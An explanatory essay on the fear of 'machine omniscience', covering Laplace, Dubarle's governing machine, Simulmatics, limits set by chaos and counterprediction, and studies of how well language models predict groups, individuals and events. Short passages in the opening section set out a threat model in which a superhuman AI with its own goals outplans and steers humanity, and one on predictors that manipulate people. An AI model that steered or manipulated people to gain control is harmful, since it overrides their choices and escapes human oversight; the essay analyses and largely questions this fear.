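# Machine omniscience: prediction, control and the fear of systems that anticipate every human response

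## What is the fear of an all-predicting machine?

Machine omniscience is the supposed ability of a computer system to predict every response a person or group will make. The term is narrower here than in theology, because the system need only predict what people will do in response to whatever it does. Some people fear that a machine with this ability would in effect control what happens, because it would foresee even attempts to resist it. The idea is older than the computer and now appears in two different debates, one about artificial intelligence that might outplan humanity and the other about companies and governments that treat people according to forecasts of their behaviour.

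### The argument

Written out as an argument, the fear looks like this:

1. For each thing the system might do, it foresees how people would respond.
2. Whoever foresees the response to each available act can pick the act that brings about the response they want.
3. So what happens is the system's choice.
4. Resistance is one more response, so the system has foreseen that too.
5. So nobody can change the outcome by resisting.

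Line 1 requires more than it seems to. It covers everything the system might do, most of which it never will do, so it requires knowing how people would behave in a great many situations that never occur. One question is whether any machine could foresee that much. How well present AI systems predict people and events is a separate and easier question, because experiments bear on it. A third question is what happens when a forecast changes the behavior it predicts, since people who learn of a forecast may then act differently.

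Line 2 moves from predicting responses to producing an intended one. A chess player in a lost position may foresee every reply to every move and still lose, because no good move is available. Does foreseeing an opponent's moves guarantee victory, or only the best available result? If the system does produce the intended response, the means matter too. An honest warning and a clever lie can both produce a predicted response, which raises the question of when anticipating a person becomes manipulating them.

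Line 3 has a gap, because a system that can choose its actions for their effect on people may not do so. A program that issues weather forecasts, for example, seems to have no use for people's responses. Would a system trained only to predict still learn to steer people? If so, can engineers build a predictor that gains nothing by steering? Line 3 also raises the reverse question of whether forecasts that keep coming true show that the forecaster is in control.

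The last two lines are weaker than they sound. A government can predict the exact day of a general strike and still give in to it. Resistance may *feel* pointless more because of psychology, and whatever makes machines seem able to predict people, than because of anything the machines can do.

Two fears rest on this argument, and the evidence bears on them differently. In one, the system is a superhuman AI that plans against humanity as a good chess program plans against a beginner. This version requires an AI that has its own goals and acts on them. It also requires extremely good foresight, since a single response that the AI failed to foresee might stop it. In the other version, the system is an institution, such as a government, a bank or an advertising platform, that governs people through forecasts about them. (The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes up this version in her book *Prophecy*.)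 The institution needs much less foresight. A lender that guesses right somewhat more often than its rivals makes money on the average borrower, even when it is wrong about a particular one. The institution also had its goals and power before it had the forecasts, so this version doesn't need to explain how it got them.

### Forecasts, control and steering

A forecast about people nearly always comes with a probability. In his *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace measured the probability of an event by dividing the number of cases that favour it by the total number of cases, all of them equally possible. A fair die has six faces, so the probability of a four is one sixth. Laplace added that probability depends partly on what we know and partly on what we do not. Someone who has glimpsed the top card of a deck should give a different probability for that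 same card from someone who has not.

A probability is neither right nor wrong on a single occasion, so one has to judge a forecaster over many. The usual minimum standard is calibration, which means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This standard is easy to meet. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. An omniscient forecaster would announce either 0 or 100 per cent each day and never be wrong. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a system is close to omniscience.

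A forecast's effect also depends on who hears it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence their targets, takes a distinction between private and public predictions from the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. A private forecast stays hidden from everyone who could react to it. A public forecast reaches the people it concerns, or those who decide about them, before the outcome. By this definition a credit score is public even if the applicant never sees it, because the loan officer does. Public forecasts can move events away from what was predicted or toward it. If a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it.

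The platform can thus predict its visitors' behaviour accurately in two ways. It can find out what they like, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can push them towards viewing habits that suit its forecasts or its other objectives, which they call steering. Similarly, a parent can predict that a child will be asleep by eight because they know the child's habits or because they plan to turn off the light.

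Control also needs a definition, because the whole argument depends on it. A system controls an outcome if the outcome depends on what the system does *and* the system selects its actions for their effect on that outcome. By this definition, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but a thermometer does not, however accurate it is. The navigation service falls in between, because traffic depends on its announcements, but it does not control the traffic as long as it is only trying to report road conditions. If it started announcing clear roads in order to send cars down them, it would control the traffic to the extent that drivers complied.

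People often predict events they do not control. Laplace's own example is the comet that Edmond Halley predicted would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The comet did return, but Halley's prediction did not cause it to.

### From Laplace's intelligence to the People Machine

Laplace's 1814 essay, developed from a lecture of 1795, contains the best-known description of an all-predicting mind. Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that could analyse all these data. For such an intelligence, he writes, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace made no exception for human decisions. He held that even the freest will needs a motive to determine it, and that if a person chose to act in one situation and not in another exactly like it, the choice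 would be an effect without a cause.

Laplace uses the passage to explain probability, which exists only because human beings are not like this intelligence. He thought they would always remain infinitely far from it. Unlike the machine in the modern fear, his intelligence makes no forecasts and pursues no goals, and nobody reacts to it. Something like line 1 of the argument is true of it, but line 2 never comes up.

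Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, theologian and logician, proposed a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, that would be part of the world it predicted. He did so in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of *Cybernetics*, the book in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle proposed the machine even though, as Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*, Wiener's book had been out for barely two months and there was hardly a working computer anywhere in the world. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review in full.

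Dubarle imagines that machines might collect information on production, markets and opinion, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out the most probable course of events. He concedes that human affairs permit only probable values, but anti-aircraft predictors already worked with such values. Given the type of aircraft, its path so far and the fact that the pilot knew he was under fire, they estimated where it would most probably be a moment later. The example is apt because the pilot is trying not to be predicted. Deciding what to do with such estimates also seemed feasible, since one could conceive of machines that played chess. Dubarle suggests that politics resembles a game in the sense of John von Neumann's mathematical theory of games, though one with incomplete rules. A state equipped with the machine would be the best-informed player on every front and the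 only one to coordinate all the partial decisions. It could then force every other player, in any circumstances, to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without using violence from outside the game.

Dubarle's argument is nearly the same as the one above, but it is stronger in one respect because he does not claim that the state would foresee each act of each citizen. The other players may do as they like, but the state has made every course except one ruinous. Much of its control therefore comes from its position in the game, which gives it a power over the other players' options that a well-informed spectator would not have.

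Dubarle doubted that the machine would arrive soon. The amount of information involved was one obstacle, but he thought the instability of predictions was a bigger one. The rules of human games change over time, he argued, partly because the players react to each result. His example was the Gallup poll's failure to predict Harry Truman's victory in that autumn's American presidential election. As far as he could see, predictions could be stable only if most players were sufficiently unaware of what was going on, which skilled players could exploit and even arrange, or if they were willing to leave decisions to a privileged few. Dubarle's governing machine therefore works only as long as its forecasts stay private or the people who hear them choose to go along. He thought the resulting world would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

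Wiener quoted most of this with admiration in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), but he saw a different danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to achieve "autonomous control over humanity". He worried instead that a person or group might use such machines, helpless by themselves, to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders might adopt techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had conceived them. He believed that something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War. He explicitly held this institutional version of the fear in preference to the fear that machines would take control themselves.

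One of Wiener's reasons is dated. The crudeness of machines in the 1950s is not evidence about machines now, and he wrote only that the machine could not *yet* take account of the vast range of probability in human life. His other reason was that a machine could dominate a society, he thought, only once the statistical differences among individuals had vanished. As a point about forecasting, this is right at least in direction, because a forecast for the average person fits each individual better when people are more alike. Wiener did not dismiss the autonomous machine altogether. A few pages later he compares a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, since nothing obliges it to make decisions that people would have made or would accept.

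Ten years after Dubarle's article, a company set out to sell something like his machine. The Simulmatics Corporation opened in New York on 18 February 1959 under Edward Greenfield, an advertising man, to help return the Democratic Party to the White House. According to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, a review of the historian Jill Lepore's book about the firm, the company's staff fed 100,000 voter surveys from the pollsters Gallup and Roper into a program they called the People Machine. It sorted voters into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an excerpt from Lepore, adds that the researchers grouped political issues into 52 clusters and could simulate how each segment of the electorate would respond to any move a candidate might make. This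 was a small-scale version of line 1 of the argument, applied to types of voter rather than individual people.

In December 1960, just after John F. Kennedy's narrow victory, *Harper's Magazine* caused alarm by reporting that a secret computer had advised him to stand firm on civil rights and confront anti-Catholic prejudice openly. Newspapers across the country took up the story of a "robot campaign strategist", and *Before Google and Facebook* (Mnookin, 2020) recounts that the scandal briefly threatened the legitimacy of the new presidency. It also explains that the *Harper's* author had edited the reports he described, and that within months he held a stake in the company and the title of "information manager". The fear persisted after the news coverage faded, and in 1964 Eugene Burdick, a political scientist whom Greenfield had recruited, published a novel called *The 480*. (Roughly)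 Daily's *What might once have been called advertising must now be understood* (2020) recalls that the novel's advertisements asked readers, "Which category have they put you in?"

The alarm had little basis. Much of the advice to Kennedy repeated what his own circle already believed, and the Defense Department's research agency, which supplied 70 per cent of Simulmatics' revenue, concluded that the company looked like "a sham". After the election, while working in Rochester, New York, Simulmatics issued what it called an unqualified prediction of violence at about 11 p.m. on Sunday, July 23. It is unclear whether a riot took place. Simulmatics insisted that it had, and that the presence of the police had defused it. Once the police know of a forecast, a quiet night is not clear evidence that it was wrong, because they may have prevented the violence. A forecaster can therefore look prescient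 for some time, though Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970.

Companies are again selling simulated populations, now with better machines. One of them, Simile, which grew out of Stanford University, made its public debut in February 2026 with $100 million in funding and clients already using its models. According to Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026), the company builds its models from the data of hundreds of thousands of people who signed up for its studies. The pharmacy chain CVS uses them as simulated focus groups, and Gallup, the pollster in Dubarle's example, uses them for digital polling panels. Simile's chief executive, Joon Park, says that the system predicts about 80 per cent of the questions analysts ask when a company presents its quarterly results, so executives can rehearse their answers. How accurate such simulations are in general is a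 matter for experiment, but investors are already backing them. In July 2026, Simile raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). It hopes eventually to simulate all of the world's roughly 8 billion people.

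## Could any machine foresee everything a person will do?

A machine almost certainly could not foresee everything a person will do, for two unrelated reasons. Tiny errors in its information can grow until its forecast is worthless, and a person who learns of a forecast can do the opposite. But neither reason rules out a machine that foresees a great deal, and the second barely weakens line 1 of the argument.

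### Chaos and the pinball

Laplace's intelligence is never wrong because it knows the position of everything exactly. A real machine has to measure, and every measurement contains some error. A small measurement error usually causes a small error in the forecast, but in a chaotic system errors grow exponentially, so even a tiny one soon ruins the forecast.

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how soon this happens in a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is at least 5 cm. The ball moves at constant speed and bounces off a disk as light bounces off a mirror, so the geometry is simple and nothing is random.

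Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns it through 2θ. Now suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance db. The angle at which the ball strikes is then off by dθ = db / (R cos θ), which is at least db / R, and the direction in which it leaves is off by twice that. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

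2L × dθ ≥ (2L / R) × db = (10 / 2) × db = 5 db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to about 0.04 mm after eight bounces, roughly the width of a fine hair. After twelve bounces it is 10⁻¹⁰ m × 5¹², or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the middle may miss it.

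Better equipment helps little. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after about four bounces, and one whose aim is a million times better, accurate to a single atom, can follow it for only eight more. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing its position more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit is too strict, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he cites, restricts heavy objects much less than light ones, and a steel ball is very heavy by quantum standards. But the correction makes little difference, since reducing the error to a millionth of an atom's width would add only eight or nine bounces.

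### From pinballs to people

It is much harder to show that people are chaotic in the relevant way than to show that pinballs are. Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. For atomic errors to affect a person's conduct, they would have to grow at every scale from the molecule to the whole brain, and one stable level in between could stop them. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a level. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which is a reasonable guess.

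There is also evidence on the other side, because brains do many things reliably. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that human brains have got people to the moon and kept them alive in Antarctica, which they could hardly do if chance governed everything they did. The commenter granted that chaos would prevent anyone from forecasting a person's exact thoughts days ahead, but thought it would be crazy to expect that.

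Averages may be predictable even where the details are chaotic. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful weather simulation at about ten days. Beyond that, the historical climate of a place gives a better forecast, and quite a good one. In January, anyone can say that August in Paris will be warmer than February, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on 12 August. Similarly, a machine may predict with near certainty that a woman will go to work on a particular morning three weeks from now, even if it can't predict what she will say at dinner that day. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash their cars without knowing which ones.

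Averages can be unpredictable too. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose statistics drift unpredictably, and others that settle into different patterns depending on how they start. Societies may well behave like this at times, for instance during a revolution, when people's past habits are a poor guide to what they will do. Dubarle raised a similar worry about his governing machine, arguing that the rules of human games change as people play them.

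Chaos therefore limits how detailed a forecast of human behaviour can be and how far ahead it can reach. It interferes much less with predicting how someone will react to a message in the next minute than with predicting how a whole society will behave over ten years, as people react to one another's reactions.

### The person who does the opposite

The logical limit would remain even if every measurement were perfect. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, imagines a super-observer who knows the complete state of a man's brain just before he chooses between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Even if the brain works entirely by cause and effect, MacKay thinks the observer could not write down an infallible forecast and hand it to the man. Reading the forecast would change the man's brain, and the observer based the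 forecast on the brain as it was before. If the observer allows for the effect of reading, he gets a new forecast, whose effect he must allow for in turn, and so on without end.

In a later talk, *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) concedes that the regress sometimes stops. Reading a forecast of their own breathing rate may excite someone and so change the rate, but a scientist could calculate this effect in advance and find a figure that will be right once the person has read it. Such a forecast is a fixed point, and mathematicians have worked out when one must exist. MacKay thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, since that part would already have to be in the state that reading the description produces. He therefore called a free choice "logically indeterminate" for the person making it. Until they choose, there is no complete account of the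 choice that they would be right to believe, even if an observer who keeps quiet has an accurate one.

MacKay's argument is more convincing for a complete description of a brain than for a forecast of what a man will eat for breakfast. If the man loves porridge and doesn't care what anyone predicts, the forecast "porridge" will come true even after he has read it. MacKay does show that the forecast doesn't bind him, since he can decide again after reading it. But we can be sure the forecast will fail only if the person reading it wants it to fail.

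In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) described what he called a "contrapredictive", a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. In the most interesting version of his argument, nobody announces the forecast. The predictor tries to infer the person's choice from a body of information, but she has the same information, and the time and skill to work out whatever follows from it. Suppose the information implies that she will choose porridge. She works this out too, and chooses prunes. So the information implies either a false forecast or none at all.

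Scriven thought that this was worse for the predictor than the familiar trouble with announced forecasts, which the predictor can avoid by keeping them secret. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not", he wrote. However often the predictor reverses his forecast, the chooser can work out the reversals too, and she will defy whichever forecast he finally settles on.

In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this proof. The predictor and the chooser each have to follow the other's reasoning to the end, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. For any given chooser there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and vice versa. But Scriven's proof requires a pair in which each has enough against the other, and nothing guarantees that such a pair is possible.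 Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

Without that premise, the outcome depends on who has more computing power. The forecast succeeds if only the predictor finishes calculating, because the chooser never learns what to defy. If the predictor doesn't finish, he can only guess. Scriven could try giving the chooser unlimited time, but then the predictor could have it too. Lewis and Richardson show that both would then calculate forever, and the chooser would never choose, unless the hidden premise is true after all.

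Their reply bears directly on the fear of an all-predicting machine. Scriven's chooser is safe because she knows everything the predictor knows and can reason just as far. Someone facing a superhuman AI, or a company with records on millions of customers, knows less than the predictor and cannot reason as far. Scriven did suggest that the chooser could employ observers of her own, since what one observer can learn about her, another can too. But they would protect her only if they were about as good as the machine.

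### When the machine must show its forecast

Computing power stops mattering if the predictor has to reveal the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, take a voter in a referendum who will vote either 0 or 1. At a fixed time before the vote, the predictor must write down a forecast P, and the voter sees it. The forecast is correct if P equals the vote, A. But this voter always does the opposite, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy

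P = not-P,

which is impossible. The predictor may be as fast as one likes, because the voter does not need to calculate anything, only to read the forecast and have time to react.

Even a simple machine can defy a forecast of its own behavior. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box, which a beginner could build, that flashes red when someone feeds it the forecast "green" and green when someone feeds it "red". Scriven offered himself as evidence that people can do the same. If someone announced whether he would turn his head left or right, he would turn it the other way. Even if the announcements are only guesses, his defiance is still evidence that he could defy the forecast of a truly omniscient psychologist, because there are only two possible forecasts and each guess has an even chance of matching the omniscient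 one. If he defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024.

The forecast fails here because it is itself one of the causes of the event, not because of chaos. As Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, one can build the box so that small measurement errors make no difference to which light comes on, and switch it on well within the period that the predictor can foresee. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor has to write 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the voter will vote 1, but the predictor still can't write 1 without making it false. An observer outside the universe would not have this problem, because the voter could not react to its forecast. Rummens and Cuypers therefore reject Scriven's claim that the information implies no true forecast, since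 it may well imply one that the predictor cannot deliver.

Ismael gives another reason why nothing inside the universe could be a Laplacean intelligence. However many facts about the past a machine collects, they settle the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and the machine can't establish that from the facts it has. Relativity makes the problem worse because nothing travels faster than light, so nobody on Earth can detect today a signal from deep space that will first arrive tomorrow. This is a real limit on total omniscience, but signals from deep space seldom affect what people do.

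### Wolpert's limits on every device

The most general result of this kind comes from *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), by David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute. Wolpert treats anything that acquires information, whether by predicting, observing, remembering or controlling, as an "inference device" that takes a question about the world and gives a yes-or-no answer. He proves that every such device has some question it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. The simplest is "Will you answer no to this question?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because it did not answer no. If it answers no, it is wrong because the correct answer was yes.

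The question is about the state of the world, even though it looks like a trick with words, because the device's answer is a physical event like any other. The theorem would hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and for a computer more powerful than any that mathematicians think possible. Building a second machine to answer the questions the first cannot doesn't help, because the two together count as one larger device, which also has a question it cannot answer.

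Wolpert's other theorem shows that two devices that can be set up independently cannot both infer each other's conclusions. Suppose one device, Bob, is asked whether the other, Alice, will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if his answer matches Alice's, and Alice is right only if hers is the opposite of his, so they cannot both be right. So among any number of independent devices, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others.

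These theorems prove that Laplace's intelligence could not exist inside the universe it predicts, but they do little to rule out a machine that predicts people. The machine is certain to fail only on a question about its own answer. A question about a person is of this kind only if her behaviour depends on that answer, as it does when she resolves to do whatever the machine predicts she won't. The "at most one" in Wolpert's second theorem also permits roughly the world people fear, in which a single machine foresees what everyone else will conclude and nobody can foresee the machine.

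### What a private forecast can still get right

All these logical arguments depend on the forecast reaching the person, either because somebody reveals it or the person can work it out. If the predictor seals it in an envelope until after breakfast, the arguments no longer apply. MacKay himself said that an observer who kept quiet could forecast the choice accurately, if the brain is a deterministic system. He denied only that such a forecast was "the truth", because he thought the truth must be something anyone would be right to believe. Rummens and Cuypers rightly find this notion of truth highly implausible. If the sealed forecast is "porridge" and the man eats porridge, the forecast was true, even if he would have eaten something else after reading it.

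A private forecast can even cover how a contrary person will respond to announced forecasts. Ismael's box defeats any machine that must announce the colour correctly, but the machine can still predict that announcing "red" will produce green and announcing "green" will produce red. Line 1 of the argument requires only this, because it concerns the response to each thing the machine might do, including making an announcement. If the announcement doesn't have to be correct, the machine can produce either colour by announcing the other, so someone who defies every forecast is as easy to direct as someone who obeys every forecast.

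Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people, who are less mechanical than the box, defy a forecast under some conditions and go along with it under others. One reason to defy it is learning that the predictor means to manipulate them. It therefore matters whether a machine can use a forecast without revealing it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who sees a driver's terrible record and immediately rejects his application. The agent hasn't announced his forecast, but the driver can infer it, and may drive more carefully and prove it wrong. Scriven therefore advised a predictor with secret information to save it for an occasion when a great deal is at stake, because using the information may reveal it.

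How much protection this gives depends on the case. A driver refused by a person across a desk can guess the reason. It is much harder to guess what forecast shaped the order of videos on a screen, and most viewers never try.

### Predictable but free

None of this settles whether people are free, because being predictable is different from being unfree. Ismael's box falsifies every forecast it receives, but nobody would call it free. And if someone predicts that a man will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, and he does so because he sees no good reason not to, the forecast hasn't made him less free, as Rummens and Cuypers argue. MacKay thought we should expect a rational choice to be closely linked to the state of the brain just before it, since the person who decides is then the same one who weighed the reasons.

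Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, treats the ability to act against any announced forecast as a kind of freedom, while Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, disputes that the paradox supports free will. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism alarms people because it suggests that they are marionettes whose every move the distant past has fixed. Whether that is true does not depend on whether a machine can predict what they will do.

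## How well do present AI systems predict people and events?

Present AI systems predict the average response of a large group well and the response of one particular person badly. The best of them now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. These abilities are separate, so a good result for groups or events does not show that a machine can predict what a given person will do.

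### Groups

Much of the evidence about groups comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same question. Suppose half the people read a plain description of a new tax, and the other half also read that the money will go to hospitals. If average support is 40 out of 100 in the first half and 46 in the second, mentioning hospitals raised support by 6 points. Predicting this effect means predicting how people would respond to each of two messages, a small part of what line 1 of the argument requires.

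In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. They prompted the model to respond to each experiment's texts as a representative sample of Americans would, and used the difference between the average responses to two texts as the predicted effect. In their working paper, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and also reports a strong correlation.

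A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted effects rose exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relation between them. Squaring 0.85 gives about 0.72, so the predictions account for roughly 72 per cent of the variation among the real effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by the time the model's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorised the results. When the researchers pooled the guesses of human forecasters, these were about as accurate as GPT-4's predictions.

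The predictions were worse for a separate collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still about as good as experts' pooled forecasts. A megastudy compares many ways of changing the same attitude or behaviour, so a forecaster has to predict finer differences, which may explain the lower correlations.

GPT-4 also consistently overestimated how large the effects would be. Its predictions could still correlate highly with the real effects, because correlation does not depend on scale. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 156 psychology experiments with three language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, but typically at two to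 three times the human size. They did worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, and on socially sensitive topics. A campaign that used such a model to choose among slogans might well pick the best one but overestimate how many minds it would change.

Extra training on human data helps language models predict how people respond. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. For experiments the models had not seen, the best one's predictions matched the spread of people's real answers 36 per cent better than before the training, although this is an improvement only in predicting groups.

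### Individuals

To predict individuals, researchers build digital twins by giving a language model one person's data and prompting it to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test so far. The researchers invited people who had already answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took about two and a half hours on average, to take part in 19 new studies. They then put the same study questions to each person's twin. The studies had 164 preregistered outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or how likely they were to apply for a job.

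Peng and colleagues also tested models that knew less about each person, and they compared all of them with answers drawn at random.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average miss on a scale from 1 to 7 | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.51 points | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 1.52 points | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 1.60 points | 0.080 |
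| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 2.23 points | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 sounds as if the twin gave the right answer three times out of four, but accuracy here measures distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point on a scale that spans six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, even though its answer is wrong. Random answers score 0.629 because most of them fall fairly close to the person's answer. Always guessing the middle can score higher. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a program that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average and score 0.75, slightly more than the twins.

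The comparisons in the table are therefore more informative than the score. Giving the model a person's 500 answers made its predictions only 0.09 points more accurate on a seven-point scale than giving it no information about that person. The answers produced no statistically significant improvement over 14 facts such as age, income, religion and party.

The twins do better on correlation, though the correlations are still low. Correlation measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others. Suppose two people with the same demographic profile answer 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point on every answer, so they are equally accurate, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. A company looking for its most likely customers needs only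 the order, so the 500 answers may be more useful to it than one would expect from the accuracy figures. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

A much more impressive figure, 85 per cent, comes from an earlier study on which the company Simile built its business. Its authors made twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The 85 per cent is a ratio:

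relative accuracy = the twin's accuracy / the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so dividing a digital twin's accuracy by people's own consistency is a reasonable way to judge how close the twin comes to the best achievable score. But it makes the figure larger. In an earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, people's own repeated answers scored only about 82 per cent, so an accuracy of 72 per cent became a relative accuracy of 88 per cent. The raw accuracy in the new studies was no worse than 72 per cent. The new result is disappointing because of how the twins compared with models that had little or no personal data, a comparison the earlier test left out.

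The interview study also reported a correlation much higher than 0.20, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. Almost everyone prefers a pay rise to a parking fine, so a twin based only on general preferences would correlate well with each person across many questions like this, without distinguishing between any two people. The interviews may also contain more useful information than 500 survey answers. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the data are not public and the survey's questions are so well known that the model may have been trained on them.

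To see whether a stronger model would do better, Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others, as well as Centaur, a model specially trained on human behaviour. None beat GPT-4.1, the model behind the main results. Its correlation rose to 0.232 when they removed the randomness from its answers. Models have improved a great deal in the year since Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the newest may do better. But even the newest models have trouble predicting experiments in a familiar field. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked current models to predict the results of proposed changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82 per cent of the changes but accounted for only about half of the variation in their outcomes.

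The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model given no personal data than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate. The twins were also too well informed and too rational. People tend to stick with an option already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed one. This weakens line 1 of the argument, which mostly concerns situations that cannot be in any model's training data.

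The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If the same holds for other systems, people with unusual convictions would be harder to predict than most, and they may be among the most likely to resist.

### Events

Forecasting events is a different skill from predicting one person's behaviour, since an election result, for example, depends on millions of people and rarely on one person's mood. AI has improved at it very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at forecasting. It has measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event 80 per cent scores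 (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected that the best model would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked first, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine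 them. It also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had shown superforecasters leading the best AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where coin-flipping scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, so even the superforecasters were far from omniscient.

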